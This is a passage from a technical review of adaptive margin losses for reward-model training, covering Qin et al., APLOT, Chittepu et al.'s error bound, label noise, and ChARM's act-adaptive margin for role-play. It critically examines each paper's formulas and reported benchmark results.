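| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 66.9% | +1.1 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Llama chat, 7 billion | 71.0% | +0.4 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

The method scored higher in all 30 comparisons, which is unlikely to be chance, although most of the gains are under one point. The 6.3-point gain is an outlier from the smallest model on the Anthropic data. With plain training, that model reached only 58.9%, compared with 69.4% for the next-largest model, so it had probably not finished learning. A margin increases the gradient on correctly ranked pairs and could partly make up for too little training. Qin and colleagues can't rule out this explanation because they did not tune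 the learning rate separately for the two losses.

These results are now mainly of historical interest because they provide little evidence about the much stronger models that developers use today. The gain was smallest for the strongest base model, which dates from 2023. The accuracy tests were also in-domain, with each dataset split into training and test sets, even though the paper was motivated by poor generalisation to unfamiliar text.

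The closest thing to an out-of-domain test was best-of-N sampling on 500 prompts, with up to 256 responses per prompt. GPT-4 and a larger reward model judged the results. Win rates over a baseline stayed above 50%, but for the smaller of two language models they peaked at 64 responses with the 410-million-parameter reward model and at 8 with the 2.8-billion-parameter one, then levelled off or fell slightly. An early peak suggests that choosing from more responses exposed the reward model's errors.

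The method has a more basic problem with subjective text. A narrow gap may mean that the reward model hasn't yet learned a real difference, or that people are divided. If readers split 55 to 45 over two story endings, the plain loss is lowest at a gap of 0.20. With a batch average of 1.5, the method applies the margin to labels on both sides, and the loss is lowest at a gap of 0.54, which corresponds to a split of about 63 to 37. As training widens the gaps on other pairs, the average rises and the distortion grows.

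### Optimal transport between chosen and rejected responses

In *APLOT*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2025) also aim for larger margins on pairs that are hard for the model. They measure difficulty by the similarity of the two responses as well as the gap in their scores. They combine the two measures with optimal transport, which compares two collections by finding the most efficient way to move one onto the other.

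Each batch of N pairs supplies N chosen and N rejected responses. The margins are computed in four steps:

1. For every chosen response i and every rejected response j, including those from different prompts, measure the cosine similarity Sᵢⱼ of their final hidden states and the difference in their scores, Δᵢⱼ.
2. Combine them into a cost, Cᵢⱼ = γSᵢⱼ + (1 − γ)(1 − σ(Δᵢⱼ)), where γ is 0.5. The cost is high when the responses are similar and the chosen one doesn't score much higher.
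3. Give each response a weight of 1/N and find the transport plan T that moves the weight from the chosen to the rejected responses at the lowest total cost. An added entropy term spreads the plan over many pairings and makes it faster to compute.
4. Set the margin for pair i to mᵢ = Σⱼ TᵢⱼCᵢⱼ, the cost of moving its chosen response's weight.

As printed, this formula produces almost no margin. The entries of T for one chosen response add up to 1/N, and no cost is greater than 1, so no margin can exceed 1/N. With the paper's batch size of 128, the limit is 0.008, and a margin that small changes the gradient by less than 1%. Even if the code computed margins in groups of 8 pairs, they couldn't exceed 0.125.

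Li and colleagues also test a simpler version, PointMargin, which adds up the costs without the transport weights. If a typical cost is 0.45, its margins in a batch of 128 are about 58. A margin that large gives every pair a gradient weight of almost 1, whether or not the model ranks it correctly. Both versions reportedly learned faster than the baselines and passed 90% validation accuracy within half an epoch. Margins of 0.008 and 58 are unlikely to have such similar benefits, so the code probably scales them differently from the printed formulas.

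The plan also favours low-cost pairings over hard ones, which rescaling would not fix. Suppose that each chosen response has a cost of 0.70 with its own rejected response, because both answer the same prompt, and a cost of 0.45 with every other rejected response in a batch of 128. With the paper's entropy setting of 0.1, only about 0.06% of the chosen response's weight goes to its own rejected response. The margin then depends almost entirely on unrelated responses and hardly at all on the pair's own difficulty. Comparing scores across prompts is also doubtful, because Bradley-Terry training does not set a common level for them.

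For their main comparison, Li and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on 40,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback. The RewardBench figure for APLOT is the mean of its four category scores. The 74.1% printed in the paper doesn't match those scores.

| Test | Plain Bradley-Terry | Fixed margin of 1 | APLOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified-Feedback (in-domain) | 68.8% | 69.6% | 73.8% |
| HHH-Alignment (out-of-domain) | 70.3% | 69.8% | 81.3% |
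| MT-Bench human judgements (out-of-domain) | 69.1% | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| RewardBench (out-of-domain) | 64.5% | 66.1% | 73.2% |

Gains of 5 to 11 points are far larger than most others reported for a margin. But Li and colleagues took the baseline scores from an earlier paper and trained only their own model, so differences in training may account for much of the gap. A plain model of the same size, tuned by Xie and colleagues, came within a point of APLOT on RewardBench, although it was trained on twice as many pairs.

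Another method in the same comparison achieved much of the improvement without a margin. It adds an SFT loss to the plain Bradley-Terry loss to keep the hidden states useful for generating text. It scored 71.5% on Unified-Feedback, 78.7% on HHH-Alignment and 73.0% on MT-Bench, but on RewardBench it gained only 2.3 points over the plain loss.

The results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model are more informative, because Skywork had already used the plain loss to train a strong reward model from the same base model and data.

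| Reward model | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork's model, plain loss | 92.5% | 70.1% |
| APLOT, trained from the same base model | 92.1% | 71.7% |
| APLOT, continuing from Skywork's model | 93.4% | 72.1% |

On RewardBench, APLOT did slightly worse than the plain loss when both started from the same base model. On RM-Bench it did 1.6 points better, with gains in chat and mathematics and none in code. Continuing from Skywork's finished model improved both scores. The RewardBench gain is about 0.9 points, not the 1.9 in the paper, whose printed average of 94.4% is again higher than the category scores imply. Some of that gain may come from the extra training, and a control that continued training with the plain loss would have shown whether it does.

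Li and colleagues also used the reward models to select and train language models. In best-of-N sampling with up to 405 responses to each of 300 unfamiliar prompts, the quality of APLOT's selections kept rising as the number of responses grew, while several baselines levelled off or declined. A larger Skywork reward model judged quality, so the results measure agreement with that model's scores and not directly with people's preferences. After PPO training, a Llama model averaged 58.6% on nine benchmarks with APLOT's rewards and 56.9% with Skywork's, and it scored higher with APLOT's on seven of them. The nine benchmarks cover subjects such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge, but not creative writing.

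### Why a margin might help on new data

The argument for adaptive margins combines three premises:

- Some preferences are much stronger than others.
- A loss that treats all pairs alike overfits the easy ones.
- Requiring a larger gap on strong preferences produces a scoring rule that also works on new data.

The claim that preferences differ in strength is well supported. Human ratings vary widely in every dataset that records them, and so did GPT-4's ratings in Qin and colleagues' experiment. For subjective text, however, a strong preference can mean either that individuals care a great deal or that most people agree, and an adaptive margin can't distinguish between the two.

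Li and colleagues claim that the Bradley-Terry loss can overfit to easy pairs. The loss already gives each easy pair little weight, but if most of a dataset is easy, those small weights add up, and the network can keep lowering its loss by relying more on whatever makes those pairs easy, such as length. The risk grows with repeated passes over the data, and Li and colleagues trained for two epochs, where many recipes use one. Their experiments don't measure this kind of overfitting separately. A direct test would check whether accuracy on close, unfamiliar pairs falls as the reward gaps on easy training pairs widen.

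The idea that large gaps help a model generalise comes from older work on classification, including support vector machines, which look for the boundary that is as far as possible from the training examples. Suppose the reward gap for a pair is g = w · ψ, where ψ is a list of numbers describing how the two responses differ and w is a list of learned weights. If a new pair's features differ from ψ by a distance d, its gap differs from g by at most ‖w‖d, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The ranking therefore can't flip unless d is at least g/‖w‖. With a gap of 4 and weights of length 1, the ranking stays the same for any distance below 4.

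Scaling up every weight widens the gap but leaves g/‖w‖ unchanged, so support vector machines also keep the weights small. Ordinary reward-model training does not limit the weights as strictly, so a network can meet a margin by scaling them up, without gaining any of the protection that a larger g/‖w‖ gives.

The premises also lead to different choices of margin. If the problem is overfitting on easy pairs, those pairs should have small margins, as Li and colleagues intend. Llama 2 and the ensemble method instead give larger margins to stronger preferences, and in Llama 2 the large margin slightly lowered accuracy on the closest pairs. Anyone who accepts both premises has to decide which effect is larger on their data.

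### A bound on the error rate with adaptive margins

Chittepu and colleagues give the argument a mathematical form. They consider a linear scoring rule, in which the reward gap on pair i is w · ψᵢ. The weights w have a length of at most Λ and each feature list ψᵢ has a length of at most R, so no gap can be larger than ΛR. Every training pair has a positive margin mᵢ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of n training pairs, every such rule satisfies

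error rate on new pairs ≤ L / log 2 + (2ΛR / n) √(Σ 1/mᵢ²) + √(2 log(2/δ) / n)

where L is the average margin loss on the training pairs, log(1 + exp(mᵢ − w · ψᵢ)).

The proof uses a "ramp" loss, which is 1 for a misranked pair and falls in a straight line to 0 as the gap rises from 0 to the margin. The average ramp loss on new pairs is at least as high as the error rate, so an upper limit on the ramp loss also limits the error rate. The ramp's slope is 1/m, so when the margin is small, small changes in the weights can change the loss a lot, which makes it easier for the rule to fit random noise. Adding up this effect over the training pairs produces the term with √(Σ 1/mᵢ²). The margin loss is at least log 2 whenever the gap is below the margin, so the margin loss divided by log 2 is at least as large as the ramp loss.

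Larger margins raise the training loss and lower the term for fitting noise. The table shows this trade-off, calculated from the theorem, for 10,000 training pairs that all have a gap of 4, with ΛR = 10 and δ = 0.05.

| Margin on every pair | Training-loss term | Noise-fitting term | Sampling term | Bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.03 | 47% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 30% |
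| 1.5 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 27% |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 31% |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 55% |

The bound is lowest at a margin of about 1.5, where it guarantees only an error rate below 27%, even though the rule ranks every training pair correctly. The bound is therefore much too loose to predict a real reward model's accuracy.

Varying the margin between pairs can lower the bound only by reducing the training loss. It does not reduce the noise-fitting term, because the sum of 1/m² for a given average margin is smallest when all the margins are equal. Suppose half the pairs have a gap of 6 and half have a gap of 2. With equal margins, the bound reaches its minimum of 46% at a margin of about 1. Raising the margin to 2 on the wide-gap half lowers the bound to 42%, because those pairs can meet a larger margin with little increase in training loss. This is the best theoretical support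 for giving strong preferences larger margins.

Very small margins have a disproportionate effect on the bound. If one of the 10,000 pairs has a margin of 0.001 and the rest have a margin of 1, the noise-fitting term rises from 0.2 to 2.0 and the bound becomes uninformative. The theorem does not cover margins of exactly zero, which Llama 2 used for "negligibly better" pairs. This is a serious limitation for subjective data, where close preferences are common and ought to have small margins.

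The theorem also assumes that training pairs are independent and that their margins are drawn with the data and stay fixed during training. Qin and colleagues' batch averages and APLOT's margins break these assumptions because they change as the reward model learns and depend on the other pairs in the batch. Chittepu and colleagues' own method, DPO-PoP, takes its margins from judgements about which of two preferences is stronger. They acknowledge that it doesn't meet the conditions either, and they treat the bound as intuition, not as a guarantee.

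Two further limits matter more for the claim about generalisation. First, the theorem covers every scoring rule within the size limit, however the developer trained it. A rule trained with the plain Bradley-Terry loss gets the same kind of guarantee for any positive margins chosen in advance, so the theorem doesn't show that training with a margin is better. Second, the new pairs must come from the same distribution as the training pairs, so the theorem applies only to in-domain accuracy and doesn't cover a reward model trained on chat and tested on fiction.

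Chittepu and colleagues nevertheless use the bound to explain results on unfamiliar data. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with two versions of their method. One pairs preferences at random, so that strong preferences determine the training signal more often. The other compares every preference with several weaker ones, which puts more small margins into the data and should make the bound worse. The random version did better on RewardBench (78.9% against 76.7%) but much worse on test pairs like the training data (71.1% against 80.0%), where the theorem comes closest to applying. These results can all be consistent with a loose upper bound, but they give no reason to think that the noise-fitting term determines accuracy in practice.

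### Noisy labels and noisy margins

A margin estimated by a model could make a wrong label more influential. Suppose an annotator clicked the wrong response and a separate reward model or ensemble supplies the margin. The table shows how strongly the wrong label influences the new model, where the reward gap is the reward of the clicked response minus that of the other response.

| Reward gap | Weight, margin of −2 | Weight, no margin | Weight, margin of 2 |
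|---|---|---|---|
| −2 (new model disagrees with the label) | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 2 (new model has learned the wrong label) | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 |

If the ensemble has learned the general pattern of preferences, it will score the wrongly preferred response lower and give the pair a negative margin, which reduces the label's effect on training. If it has memorised the label, the margin will be positive and will increase that effect, especially once the new model has learned the error too. Developers can reduce this risk by computing each pair's margin with reward models trained on other pairs. They would also have to allow negative margins, since setting them to zero removes the correction.

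The same correction also reduces the influence of minority tastes. If most readers don't like bleak endings, a reward model can't distinguish a sincere choice by a reader who does from a careless click. In both cases the ensemble's prediction contradicts the label, and the negative margin reduces the label's influence. This usually helps on factual questions, but on fiction it moves the reward model further towards the majority's taste.

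Batch-average margins carry less risk of favouring wrong labels over correct ones. Suppose the pair with a gap of −1 in the batch of four above is mislabelled. The margin raises its weight from 0.73 to 0.92, but it raises the weight of the close, correctly ranked pair much more, so the mislabelled pair's share of the total weight falls from 64% to 55%. Qin and colleagues argue that margins make a reward model more robust to noisy labels, but they did not test this by adding noise.

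Li and colleagues added 20% label noise to 20,000 of Skywork's training pairs and compared five losses. All three tests were out-of-domain because the training data came from Skywork.

| Loss | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 71.5% | 72.9% | 72.7% | 72.4% |
| Label smoothing | 70.6% | 76.6% | 71.3% | 72.8% |
| Fixed margin | 70.4% | 77.6% | 73.9% | 74.0% |
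| PosReg, another variant of the plain loss | 71.1% | 79.2% | 75.1% | 75.1% |
| APLOT | 71.8% | 81.8% | 74.9% | 76.2% |

APLOT had the highest average, so its margins did not visibly strengthen the effect of the wrong labels. But nearly four fifths of its lead over the plain loss comes from HHH-Alignment. The scores on that test are all multiples of 1/192, which implies about 192 pairs, so the 8.9-point lead amounts to a difference of 17 pairs in a single training run. On Unified-Feedback the lead is 0.3 points. The experiment also has no matching run without noise, so it can't show whether APLOT loses less accuracy to bad labels or would have been just as far ahead with clean ones.

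The table raises another doubt about the large gains in the main comparison. The plain loss in the noise experiment scored higher on all three tests than the plain baseline in the main comparison, even though it was trained on half as many pairs, from a different source, with deliberately damaged labels. Li and colleagues don't name the base model for the noise experiment, and a larger model might explain the higher scores. If it doesn't, the baseline borrowed for the main comparison was poorly trained.

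Chittepu and colleagues tested the effect of noisy margins by randomly flipping 10%, 30% and 50% of the labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, while leaving the preference labels unchanged. As more labels were flipped, the models' reward gaps matched the original preference strengths less well, and the quality of their generated text fell. At 50% the flipped labels carry no information, yet the version with many weak comparisons became slightly more accurate on in-domain pairs. They conclude that this version's high accuracy may come mostly from how it samples the comparisons, not from the strength information in the margins.

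Chittepu and colleagues then made mistakes more likely in comparisons between preferences of similar strength, as they would be for real annotators. At the noisiest setting, the label is right only 56% of the time even when two preferences differ in strength by 4 points. Accuracy and win rates held steady or rose slightly as this noise increased, which they take as evidence of robustness. But the random version's win rate was already 56% at the mildest setting, down from 62% in the main experiment without noise. Mild noise may therefore have been enough to remove most of the benefit of the strength labels.

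## Margins taken from the reward model's own likelihoods

Fang, Lin and colleagues introduced the act-adaptive margin in *ChARM* (May 2025) for role-play, in which a language model speaks as a character such as Doraemon or Daenerys Targaryen. They objected to rating-based margins because ratings are expensive to collect and make no use of what the reward model learned as a language model. To compute the act-adaptive margin, developers have to keep the next-token head, which they usually replace with the scoring layer.

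With both heads, one pass through the network gives a score for the response and a probability for each of its tokens. The margin comes from comparing the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, so it needs no second model or extra annotation.

### From KL divergence to a difference in losses

Fang and colleagues base the method on the hypothesis that a model whose own writing resembles good role-play has learned how to play a character and can therefore judge other replies better.

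To turn this into a number, they imagine two probability distributions over replies to a prompt: π_w for the kind of reply people choose and π_l for the kind they reject. The reward model's own distribution is π_θ. They compare these with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. KL(p ‖ q) is zero when p and q are identical, and it grows as q gets worse at predicting text drawn from p. The margin is

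M = KL(π_l ‖ π_θ) − KL(π_w ‖ π_θ)

M is large when the model assigns high likelihood to the chosen replies and low likelihood to the rejected ones. Fang and colleagues treat a large M as evidence that the label is right and a small M as a reason to doubt it.

Nobody knows π_w or π_l, so the formula needs simplifying:

1. KL(p ‖ q) equals H(p, q) − H(p). The cross-entropy H(p, q) is the average loss of model q on text drawn from p, and the entropy H(p) is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have.
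2. The entropies of π_w and π_l don't depend on the reward model's weights, so Fang and colleagues drop them. This leaves M = H(π_l, π_θ) − H(π_w, π_θ).
3. The dataset has one reply of each kind, so the SFT loss on that reply stands in for the average.

The result is

M = SFT loss on the rejected response − SFT loss on the chosen response

The SFT loss is a negative log-probability, so exp(M) is the model's probability of writing the chosen response divided by its probability of writing the rejected one.

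The full training loss, with g as the reward gap, is

loss = −log σ(g − M) + 0.01 × SFT loss

The last term is meant to stop reward training from damaging the writing ability that the margin relies on. The formula doesn't specify which response the term applies to, but it is presumably the chosen one. If the SFT loss is 60 on the chosen response and 62 on the rejected one, and the reward gap is 1, then M is 2, the first term is log(1 + exp(1)) = 1.31, the last term is 0.60, and the total is 1.91.

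Step 2 of the derivation has a flaw that matters for creative text: it drops entropies that can differ from prompt to prompt. This affects the result because the size of M goes into the sigmoid. Dropping a constant would be harmless if only the slope of M counted. Suppose that good replies to a prompt are varied, with an entropy of 60, and bad replies are formulaic, with an entropy of 40. If the model fits both equally well, with a KL divergence of 5 for each, the original formula gives a margin of 0. The cross-entropies are 65 and 45, so the simplified formula gives a margin of −20. The simplified margin therefore favours predictable writing, whether or not the model has learned the character.

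Step 3 adds noise, because a single reply can be much more or less probable than the average reply of its kind. An unusual word or an uncommon name lowers a reply's probability without making the reply worse.

### The effect on each pair's weight

As with other margins, each training step pushes the two scores apart with weight σ(M − g). For a pair with a reward gap of 1, the weights are:

| M | Probability of the chosen response, relative to the rejected one | Gradient weight |
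|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 times as high | 0.73 |
| 0 | Equal | 0.27 |
| −2 | 0.14 times as high | 0.05 |

A pair gets 2.7 times its usual weight when its label matches the language model's expectation, and less than a fifth of its usual weight when the label contradicts it. Like Llama 2's margins and the ensemble method, this method concentrates training on pairs that look clear, and it uses the language model's likelihoods to identify them.

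*AMaPO*, a paper about margins for training language models directly on preferences, recommends the opposite. It argues that existing margins give too much gradient to correctly ranked pairs and too little to misranked ones, and it proposes a margin that strengthens the gradient on misranked pairs.

Which policy is better depends on whether the label or the language model is wrong when they disagree. Reducing the label's weight helps if the label is wrong, but if the language model is wrong, the pair contains what the reward model still has to learn. Suppose that 10% of labels are wrong, that the likelihoods rank 60% of pairs correctly, and that the errors are independent. The likelihoods then contradict the label on 42% of pairs, and the label is wrong in only 14% of those. Wrong labels would account for half of the disagreements only if the likelihoods were as accurate as the annotators,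 at 90%. A 7-billion-parameter model's likelihoods are unlikely to be that accurate on role-play, where Fang and colleagues describe the judgements as subtle enough to need experts.

The likelihoods have one advantage over an ensemble of reward models as a check on labels. At the start of training they don't depend on any preference labels, so wrong labels can't have affected them. The SFT term gradually reduces this independence. If it applies to chosen responses, it increases the probability of every response labelled "chosen", including the mislabelled ones, and so raises their margins.

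### The language model's taste in the final reward

The act-adaptive margin also differs from a fixed margin in that it changes sign when the label does. If M is 2 for a label that favours response a, it is −2 for a label that favours response b, whereas a fixed margin of 2 stays the same for both labels.

This changes what the reward model learns from divided pairs. Let p be the share of people who prefer a, let g be a's score minus b's, and let M be the log-probability of a minus that of b. If training treats M as a constant, the average loss is

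−p log σ(g − M) − (1 − p) log σ(M − g)

and it is lowest when σ(g − M) = p, that is, when

g = log(p / (1 − p)) + M

The best gap is the plain Bradley-Terry gap plus the language model's own preference. Fang and colleagues do not derive this result, but it follows from their loss without the small SFT term, which does not involve the scores.

| Share preferring response a | Best gap, M = 2 | Best gap, M = 0 | Best gap, M = −2 |
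|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 0 | −2.00 |
| 60% | 2.41 | 0.41 | −1.59 |
| 75% | 3.10 | 1.10 | −0.90 |
| 90% | 4.20 | 2.20 | 0.20 |

In the earlier example of the bleak and happy endings, suppose readers are evenly divided. If the language model finds the happy ending 7.4 times as probable, the best reward gap is 2 in its favour. A gap of 2 would usually mean that 88% of people prefer the happy ending, but here the ranking comes entirely from the language model's likelihoods. When M is −2, response a scores higher than b only if more than 88% of people prefer it.

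A fixed margin leaves the reward difference at zero for an evenly split pair and exaggerates small majorities. The act-adaptive margin does not distort the readers' log-odds, but it adds a term that does not come from the readers. Adding this term is arguably the worse error for subjective text, because the term is largest relative to the readers' own preferences on the pairs where they disagree.

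Training with this margin is the same as training an ordinary Bradley-Terry model whose score is r(x, y) minus the log-probability of y. Subtracting the log-probabilities from the final scores would therefore recover a gap that reflects the vote. This correction would require keeping the next-token head after training, and it would remove any benefit from the language model's likelihoods.

With unlimited data, then, the plain loss would rank pairs at least as well as this one, so the margin can be justified only when data is limited. A few thousand labels, each recording a single choice, can't cover every character and scene. The language model was trained on a great deal of fiction and dialogue, and its likelihoods may contain information about how a character talks that the labels lack. The margin also gives the scoring layer a graded target for each pair, while the label shows only which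 response was preferred. If likelihood and human preference usually agree, pulling the scores towards likelihood could improve accuracy on unfamiliar characters.

Ordinary reward models already inherit some value biases from the language models they are built on. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found systematic differences in values between reward models built on Llama and those built on Gemma, and traced them to differences in the underlying language models' log-probabilities. The differences persisted in reward models trained for the study with the same source and amount of preference data. The act-adaptive margin would add to this effect by including the log-probabilities in the training target.

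In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that rewards computed from a language model's own probabilities tended to generalise worse than rewards from a separate linear layer, especially out-of-domain, even with the same data, loss function and language model. This finding applies only indirectly to the act-adaptive margin, which uses likelihoods only in training and still computes the final reward with a scoring layer.

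In role-play, the bias could favour bland, predictable lines over surprising ones that suit a character. The margin could also depend on which model wrote a reply. Fang and colleagues built a dataset of role-play dialogues, RoleplayPref, with replies from six language models. Three are Qwen2.5 models, and the team trained its reward models from one of these, the 7-billion-parameter model. A language model usually gives high probability to its own writing, so the margin would tend to favour Qwen's replies over those of Claude or GPT-4o, regardless of quality.

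### Two details that could change the method

The best-gap formula assumes that training treats M as a constant. Fang and colleagues write M as a function of the network's weights and don't mention blocking its gradient. If the gradient passes through M, training can also lower the loss by making the chosen response less probable and the rejected one more probable, which reduces M.

Suppose the reward gap g is 1 and M starts at 2, so the loss without the SFT term is 1.31. If M falls to −2, the loss drops to 0.05 although the scores haven't changed. This part of the loss depends only on g − M, so training would no longer determine how much of that difference should come from the scores, and the reward model could fit its training labels by getting worse at generating text.

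The SFT term would counteract this only once σ(M − g) is below 0.01, when M is more than 4.6 below the reward gap g. Until then, its weight of 0.01 on the chosen response is too small to outweigh the downward push on that response's log-probability. The term does not directly stop the rejected response from becoming more probable.

Treating M as a constant fits Fang and colleagues' description of it as a measure of confidence, and their finding, described below, that the margin helped even without the SFT term. This is an inference, and anyone reimplementing the method should block the gradient explicitly. M would still change during training, because the scoring layer and the next-token head share the same network.

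The second detail is that the *ChARM* formula sums the loss over all the tokens in a response, while common training libraries report the average per token. This can change the margin substantially when the responses differ in length. Suppose each token has a loss of 2, the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 60. The summed losses are 80 and 120, giving a margin of 40, while the averages are equal and give a margin of 0.

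If people preferred the longer response instead, the summed margin would be −40. At a reward gap of 1, that pair's gradient weight would be about 10⁻¹⁸, so the pair would have almost no effect on training. Pairs in which the shorter response won would have a weight of almost 1 until the gap approached 40, so the reward model would mostly learn to score short replies higher.

Averages avoid that problem but may make the margin too small to matter. With average losses of 2.3 on the rejected response and 2.0 on the chosen one, M is 0.3, which raises the weight at a gap of 1 from 0.27 to 0.33. The SFT term's contribution to the total also shrinks, from 0.80 with a summed loss of 80 to 0.02 with an average loss of 2.

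The published results don't settle whether Fang and colleagues summed or averaged the losses. Summing would discard so many labels that large gains in accuracy would be surprising. But if they averaged the losses, it is hard to see why removing a term worth about 0.02 would lower accuracy by several points.

### The 2025 role-play experiment

Fang and colleagues trained two reward models from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for two epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001. They trained the first on 4,873 expert-labelled pairs to score knowledge consistency, meaning whether a reply fits the character's identity and background. They trained the second on 4,600 pairs to score character attractiveness, which covers emotional expression, style and interactivity.

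People labelled the test pairs, half of which had characters from the training data and half new ones. "Out-of-domain" here means only that the characters are new, and the task is the same. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the reward model agreed with the human label.

| Training method | Knowledge, in-domain | Knowledge, out-of-domain | Attractiveness, in-domain | Attractiveness, out-of-domain |
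|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 62.2 | 50.8 | 58.2 | 52.0 |
| Margin only | 67.4 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 58.2 |
| Margin and SFT term | 73.8 | 63.4 | 73.6 | 59.2 |
| Margin, SFT term and self-training | 74.4 | 64.4 | 73.8 | 62.6 |

Averaged over the two kinds of character, accuracy on knowledge consistency rose from 56.5% with the plain loss to 65.0% with the margin, 68.6% after adding the SFT term, and 69.4% after self-training on unlabelled pairs. Accuracy on attractiveness rose from 55.1% to 61.5%, 66.4% and 68.2% over the same steps.

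Every score in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 test pairs per cell. This matches the stated 1,000 in-domain and 1,000 out-of-domain pairs if each set was divided equally between the two qualities. Each score then has a standard error of about 2 points, and each average about 1.5. The difference between two averages has a standard error of roughly 2.2 points if the models' mistakes are independent, and less if the models tend to get the same pairs wrong.

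By this measure, the margin's gains of 8.5 and 6.4 points are well beyond sampling error, but the further gains of 0.8 and 1.8 points from self-training are not. However, sampling error doesn't include variation between training runs, and Fang and colleagues report only one result for each version.

The SFT term helped mainly on familiar characters, where it raised accuracy by 6.4 points for knowledge and 8.8 for attractiveness. On new characters, it added only 0.8 and 1.0 points, while the margin added 11.8 and 6.2. Fang and colleagues value the SFT term for preserving role-playing ability, but because its benefit was mostly limited to familiar characters, it looks more like the model learned about those characters from their chosen replies.

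Fang and colleagues did not test the SFT term without the margin. They treat the term as part of the margin method, so their baseline has neither. The SFT term alone might have produced much of the improvement, as an SFT loss without a margin did in Li and colleagues' comparison for APLOT. The margin-only version shows that the margin helps without the term, but comparing the full method with an SFT-only version would show whether a developer needs the margin once the term is there.

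### How much of the gain comes from a weak baseline?

The plain Bradley-Terry models scored 50.8% and 52.0% on new characters. The standard error is about 2 points, so neither score is distinguishable from guessing.

The project page for *RoleRMBench & RoleRM*, a benchmark and reward model for role-play, reports that most existing reward models often do little better than random choice at judging role-play. Those models were tuned for more objective tasks such as reasoning and coding, whereas Fang and colleagues' baseline had trained on several thousand role-play pairs of the same kind as the test.

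Those pairs contain information that carries over to new characters. When Fang and colleagues trained on 2,250 pairs with the margin and SFT term, the models scored 60.2% for knowledge and 57.4% for attractiveness. These scores appear to come from the same out-of-domain test, because the scores for the larger training set match that test's results exactly. With about half the labels, the method still beat the plain loss by 9.4 and 5.4 points.

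This could mean that the method makes unusually good use of scarce labels, or that something went wrong in training the baseline. The experiment used one learning rate and two epochs, and the plain loss might have needed different settings, such as a single epoch. The plain loss can work on role-play, as the 70.4% accuracy in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* shows, although that model had more training data and was evaluated on a different test.

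Fang and colleagues could have helped to explain the gain by ranking the test pairs using only the probabilities that the untrained language model assigns to the responses, which would take little compute. If that ranking were right on about 62% of the knowledge pairs with new characters, the margin would mainly be copying it into the reward, and the reward model would have learned little about those characters from the preference labels. If it were right on nearly 50%, the gain would need another explanation, perhaps that the margin changes which pairs dominate training.

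### Tests on general benchmarks

Fang and colleagues also trained the same base model on 80,000 of Skywork's preference pairs, which are mostly about objective tasks. They compared the plain loss, margins that GPT-4o set for each pair, and the act-adaptive margin. The first table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in percent.

| Training method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
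| Plain Bradley-Terry | 88.3 | 83.1 | 90.3 | 88.0 | 87.4 |
| GPT-4o margins | 89.1 | 84.7 | 91.5 | 87.4 | 88.2 |
| Act-adaptive margin | 88.9 | 86.2 | 91.9 | 94.8 | 90.5 |

The act-adaptive margin raised the average by 3.1 points. It improved every category, including Chat-Hard, where some rating-based margins had lowered accuracy. More than half of the gain came from the reasoning category, as it did in the results that Zhang, Liu and colleagues reprinted. The baseline may be weak here too, since Skywork's own 8-billion-parameter model scored about five points higher with the plain loss. However, that model was built on a different base model, which could explain the difference.

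The results on JudgeBench are less favourable.

| Training method | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 59.7 | 62.2 | 85.7 | 59.5 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o margins | 60.4 | 66.3 | 78.6 | 59.5 | 66.2 |
| Act-adaptive margin | 64.3 | 66.3 | 75.0 | 66.7 | 68.1 |

The average rose by 1.3 points, but maths fell by 10.7. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, including 56 on maths and 42 on coding, so the fall in maths amounts to six pairs and the rise in coding to three. Overall, the plain model was right on 226 pairs and the act-adaptive model on 234. If the two models disagreed on a fifth of the pairs, a difference of eight would be about one standard error.

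The fall in maths is still hard to reconcile with the large gain in RewardBench's reasoning category, which includes maths. The format giveaways in RewardBench's maths pairs might explain the discrepancy. Likelihoods are sensitive to format, so a margin based on them could help a reward model detect these giveaways without making it better at maths. Fang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

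They conclude that how margins are constructed matters, since GPT-4o's margins produced smaller gains on RewardBench and none on JudgeBench. But the comparison may be uneven, because they don't describe adding the SFT term to the model with GPT-4o margins, so that model may have lacked part of what helped the act-adaptive one. GPT-4o's margins also depend on the scale it used, and margins that are too large or too small may fail even if they put the pairs in the right order.

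### From a 13-point gain to 4.85%

The abstract of *ChARM* reports a 13% improvement over the Bradley-Terry model. This figure is the average of the full system's gains of 12.9 percentage points in knowledge consistency and 13.1 in attractiveness. The margin accounts for about 7.5 points of the average, the SFT term for a little over 4 and self-training for 1.3.

A later paper with the same lead author, *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, July 2026), reports much smaller improvements over Bradley-Terry reward models, of 4.85% on subjective role-play and 2.95% on general tasks. It presents two versions of the margin, neither of which needs additional human annotation. Its stated aim is to handle ambiguous preferences, whereas the earlier paper's was to generalise across characters.

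| | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on role-play | 13% | 4.85% |
| Gain on general tasks | 3.1 points on RewardBench, 1.3 on JudgeBench | 2.95% |
| Method behind the headline | Margin, SFT term and self-training | Act-adaptive margin |

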